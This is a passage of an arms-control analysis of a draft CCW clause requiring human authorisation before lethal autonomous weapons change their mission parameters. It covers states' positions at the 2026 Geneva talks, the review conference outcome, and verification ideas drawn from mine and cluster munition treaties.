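The clause also applies equally to changes that tighten a weapon's settings and changes that loosen them. A drone that halved its search area, or stopped attacking one type of target, would be significantly modifying its mission parameters. Arkin's ethical adaptor makes roughly this kind of change when it disables weapons after unexpected harm. An exception for changes that can only remove attacks would let such a mechanism work without a radio link, with little risk to civilians.

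### Which weapons the clause covers

The clause applies only to lethal autonomous weapons, which the group's December text describes as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters in advance.

States spent much of their last week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, on an exception for attacks in which people have already chosen the target. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of transcripts of the talks, records how Norway understood the exception. (Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, so individual words may be wrong.) As Norway understood it, the exception would apply if the operator had picked an enemy vehicle with a particular number plate, or the convoy of tanks on a particular road,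 but not if the operator had told the weapon to attack enemy vehicles in general.

On the last day the Chair recorded a similar understanding. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people specify a class of targets and the weapon selects which objects in that class to attack, the weapon is covered. The drone in Zaporizhzhia, as investigators described it, would be covered because its makers had specified propane tanks but nobody had picked a particular tank.

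A harder case is a missile launched at one convoy that can switch to another in flight. The Chair said that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, so it would probably cover the missile. The missile's owner could reply that people had determined the target and that the ability to switch was only a backup. This matters because the clause on mission parameters applies only to systems that fit the description.

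### Objections to the clause

By September the clause was longer. The version that the United Arab Emirates read out and supported said that mission parameters could not be "substantially modified" unless a human executed or authorised the change. This was clearer than "human intervention", which might have meant only that a person was watching a screen.

An earlier draft had applied the clause only "while active in an operational context". The Chair proposed deleting these words because he thought unapproved changes were undesirable whether or not the weapon was in use. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Italy supported the clause as a limit on systems that keep learning after activation and could alter the parameters people had entered. Italy thought such systems raised the risk of unintended attacks.

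Türkiye wanted the deleted words back. It argued that without them a person would have to authorise changes throughout a system's life, but that some systems need autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications. It also offered alternative wording that would let a person authorise either the change or the later use of the changed system.

This alternative works fairly well between missions. Software could retrain itself overnight, and a commander could decide in the morning whether to use the result, though the commander would need test results to decide properly. It works less well for a drone in flight, because a commander who has lost contact cannot approve the use of a version that did not exist at launch, unless "authorise" includes approving in advance whatever the software turns into.

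Jamming is a difficulty, but commanders can often deal with it by giving the weapon conditional instructions. The commander in the earlier example could authorise the drone to search a second valley if it finds nothing in the first and loses its link. The drone would then be following its parameters when it moved on. This takes more work, because the commander would have to consider the civilians in both valleys before launch, but the clause is meant to require that.

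The United Nations transcript records other objections in the afternoon session of 1 September. Israel proposed replacing the requirement for human authorisation with a ban on modifications that would violate the laws of war. It argued that lawful updates can happen within limits set beforehand, without anybody involved at the time. That is true, but such updates would arguably be authorised already, and the proposed ban would cover only what is already illegal. The ban would also be hard to apply before an attack, because if a drone lowers its threshold, nobody may know whether the change leads to an unlawful strike until the strike happens.

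China worried that the clause could lead to constant human control and leave no room for people to give a weapon reliable authorisation in advance. This objection is consistent with the ban on evolving weapons that China proposed in its 2022 paper. The ban would have covered only weapons with all five characteristics, whereas the Geneva clause applies to every lethal autonomous weapon, including those people can stop.

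The United States called the clause problematic in both practice and law. It listed three measures that it considered always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It did not include human approval of changes to mission parameters. The legal argument has some merit, because the rules concern what an attack hits and what harm people expect from it, so an attack could comply even if software had chosen the search area.

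The ICRC reaches a different conclusion from the same rules. It holds that people who use a weapon must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects, which they cannot do if the weapon may change the area or the target types after they have made their assessment. The draft also prohibits using a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires, so the clause spells out one consequence of a rule that states seem ready to accept. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a disarmament group's account of talks in 2025, describes a British position between the two sides of this old disagreement. Britain agreed with the United States that the law does not itself require human control, but considered such control essential for complying with the law.

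Belgium supported such a rule but thought the wording too loose, because it let any human give the approval. A weapon might send its proposed change to an employee of the manufacturer, who would accept it. Belgium suggested requiring "a human operating the system". This would exclude the manufacturer, but it could still let a junior operator approve a change that only a commander should decide. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and trusted their software, and an operator asked to approve a new target class under similar pressure might simply agree. The clause would be stronger if it required approval from someone with the authority and information to set the original parameters.

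### What the adopted report kept and dropped

The Chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he replaced "substantially" with "material" throughout because he considered "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. Another United Nations transcript records that Britain had argued the day before, in a discussion of legal reviews, that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with a test of materiality. The new word probably helps those lawyers, but it doesn't specify how to measure a change either. A material change is one that matters to a decision, so the drone's lower threshold would seem to qualify if it triples the number of wrong matches, but a state would have to measure the effect to know whether it does.

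The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations disarmament office lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The clause on mission parameters had moved several times as the Chair merged and split paragraphs, and on the last day Türkiye referred to it as paragraph 36(d).

Türkiye said it understood this paragraph to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for navigation and self-protection. This is a reasonable reading, since the clause restricts changes to the parameters rather than actions within them. However, the protection then depends on how narrow the parameters are. If a commander authorises attacks on any military vehicle in a whole country until the fuel runs out, the weapon will rarely need to change its parameters. The clause therefore works only alongside real limits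 on targets, area and time.

Some of those limits weakened during 2026. Under the December text, states were to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects". That measure was gone by the time states met in September. The ICRC treats it as a restriction to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, although the December text did not use the full legal term. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily, then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The restriction would exclude buses from the target set from the start, so the weapon would not need to determine who was on board.

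The main argument against the restriction is that it goes further than existing law. An army may lawfully attack a hotel full of troops, but the restriction would stop it from using an autonomous weapon to do so. The army could still use other weapons, so the restriction would hinder it most where jamming prevents a person from guiding the strike.

The ICRC proposed restoring the restriction and adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. These are weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC is concerned about the danger to civilians and surrendering fighters, and it also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. The Chair's summary of his 3 September revisions mentions neither proposal.

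He also proposed removing the reference to the number of engagements, since the draft already told states to limit the scale of an operation. Türkiye agreed because it thought a fixed number made little sense for several platforms working together. Italy thought a limit on engagements would not be an effective control and might only lead armies to use more systems. Norway and the ICRC wanted to keep the reference as concrete guidance, and Norway pointed out that a weapon could need fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes. If the number of engagements is no longer a listed limit, it is less clear that a self-modifying weapon needs approval to raise its own limit from two strikes to five.

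Under another deleted paragraph, states were not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The Chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, New Zealand and several other states regretted the deletion. Austria later complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

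### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's review conference, which meets about every five years and can start negotiations on a new protocol. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, contains the group's two recommendations. The group asked the conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the work would continue, but did not ask for a treaty.

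Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. That is slightly more than half of the 128 parties, which might have been enough in a vote but is far from a consensus. Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the questions left open in September, and feared that states would otherwise interpret the law in many different ways. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered during the September talks, also called for negotiations. Its list of elements to keep included the requirement that only a human may change a weapon's target and mission parameters.

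Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It said existing law already applies in full, autonomous weapons may reduce the harm done in war, and each state should decide how to exercise human control. Israel also considered existing law sufficient. Türkiye wanted the text to remain a record of shared views and opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty. A practical argument for these states' position is that a treaty written now could forbid designs that later turn out to protect civilians better than people do. A badly worded clause might forbid Arkin's adaptor, for example.

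The conference reportedly gave the experts a new two-year mandate without any commitment to binding rules. The clause therefore remains a text that all 128 parties have accepted as a basis for discussion, and a state can ignore it without breaking a treaty obligation. A defence ministry may still copy the wording into its own rules, and a buyer may ask a manufacturer to show that a weapon meets the clause.

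### How a state could show that it complied

Even if a clause were binding, other states would need some way to check compliance. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code, training data or other proprietary technology. Most military powers would probably say the same, because an enemy who obtained a recogniser could test camouflage against it until a pattern worked, then paint its tanks in that pattern.

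Inspectors also could not determine the boundary of a target class from source code alone, because the network's weights define it. They would need the weights and many pictures to test them on. Even then, their findings would apply to only one version of the software, and the army could install another after they left. Remote attestation could show which version a weapon was running, but only if its owner let outsiders query it.

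In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different approach for a treaty that would require a person to control every use of force. States would keep secure records of how their weapons were used, and inspectors could examine the records if someone suspected a violation. A state would then have to disclose evidence about particular attacks instead of the weapon's design.

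Their idea could be adapted to the clause on mission parameters:

1. Before launch, the weapon stores the authorised target types, area and duration, with the name of the person who approved them.
2. During the mission, it records each change to these settings and who authorised it, together with the sensor data behind each attack.
3. Afterwards, the state computes a fingerprint of the record and gives only the fingerprint to an international body.
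4. If another state complains about an attack, inspectors ask for the record and check that its fingerprint matches.

The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the weapon, but it would stop the state from rewriting the record after a complaint. Inspectors could also choose records at random. If 1% of the records showed an unauthorised change, a sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about a 95% chance.

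The scheme has two large gaps. First, a state could falsify a record before computing the fingerprint, although it would have to do so quickly and make the false record consistent with radar tracks, wreckage and witnesses. Second, many drones explode on impact, so one without a radio link, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, would destroy its record of the flight. The state could deposit the launch settings beforehand, but nobody could prove that the drone had kept to them.

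Hardware inspections might help with weapons that are large, few and reusable. An inspector could check that a fuse has its own clock and will not arm after a set time, without learning anything about the recogniser. Inspections would help less with thousands of cheap drones, because an army can modify them in a workshop near the front.

Verification would matter even more for active shields, the engineer Eric Drexler's term from the 1980s for automated defences that would stop dangerous attacks without being usable for aggression. Patell and Guest consider such systems in *Demonstrating Restraint*. The owner has to convince a rival that the shield's target set is restricted and will stay restricted. If the rival suspects that a software update could turn interceptors into attack drones, the restriction offers little reassurance, however sincere the owner is.

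Physical limits are more convincing here than promises about software. An interceptor with fuel for 20 kilometres, based 100 kilometres from a border, cannot reach the other side whatever its software does. The rival could check the fuel tank and the base, although it would have to keep checking that nobody moved the interceptors. But a long-range drone programmed to attack only missiles could become an attack weapon after a single update. Limiting an interceptor's range also makes a missile shield less useful, because its owner may want to intercept missiles far away.

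### Numbers for mines and criteria for cluster munitions

The CCW's Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, contains a more testable rule. Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance must destroy themselves, and no more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

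If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, at most 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least 99% of them. A manufacturer can test the 120-day limit by activating mines and waiting. If none of 3,000 activated mines still works after 120 days, the test supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

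The protocol is looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires self-destruction or a similar feature only "to the extent feasible", designed to take effect when the mine no longer serves its military purpose. The United States wanted to use this looser language for deactivating autonomous weapons. It objected to the draft's requirement that people be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", arguing that the law sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. A feasibility test adapts to different weapons, but it lets the owner decide what is feasible.

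The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode on impact, then kill people years later. It exempts any munition that meets all five of its criteria. The munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than 4 kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself. Some artillery shells meet these criteria. They release two submunitions, each of which scans the ground for an armoured vehicle as it falls.

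An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, but the single-target criterion is harder to check. It limits only how many objects each submunition attacks, so a submunition that mistakes a bus for a tank still meets it. The other criteria partly make up for this, because a shell with two submunitions can hit at most two wrong targets. A similar cap would limit the damage from a drone that had changed its own target class, as long as the cap was physical, such as the number of munitions the drone could carry.

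A numerical limit would be harder to apply to self-modification than to mines. A mine's timer usually fails for reasons particular to that mine, such as a weak battery or a bad joint, so a manufacturer can learn a good deal about the rest by testing 3,000 of them. If software has a flaw that lets it change its own parameters, every drone with that software has the same flaw, and the flaw may appear only in conditions the test did not include. A rule that no more than 1 in 1,000 drones may alter its target list would therefore mean little. A better rule would specify the design, for example by requiring that mission parameters be stored where the targeting software cannot write to them.

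States negotiated the cluster munition convention outside the CCW because they could not reach consensus there. The convention's rules are strict, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the CCW. They would probably get a clearer clause on self-modification, but it would not bind several of the states most likely to build the weapons it covers.
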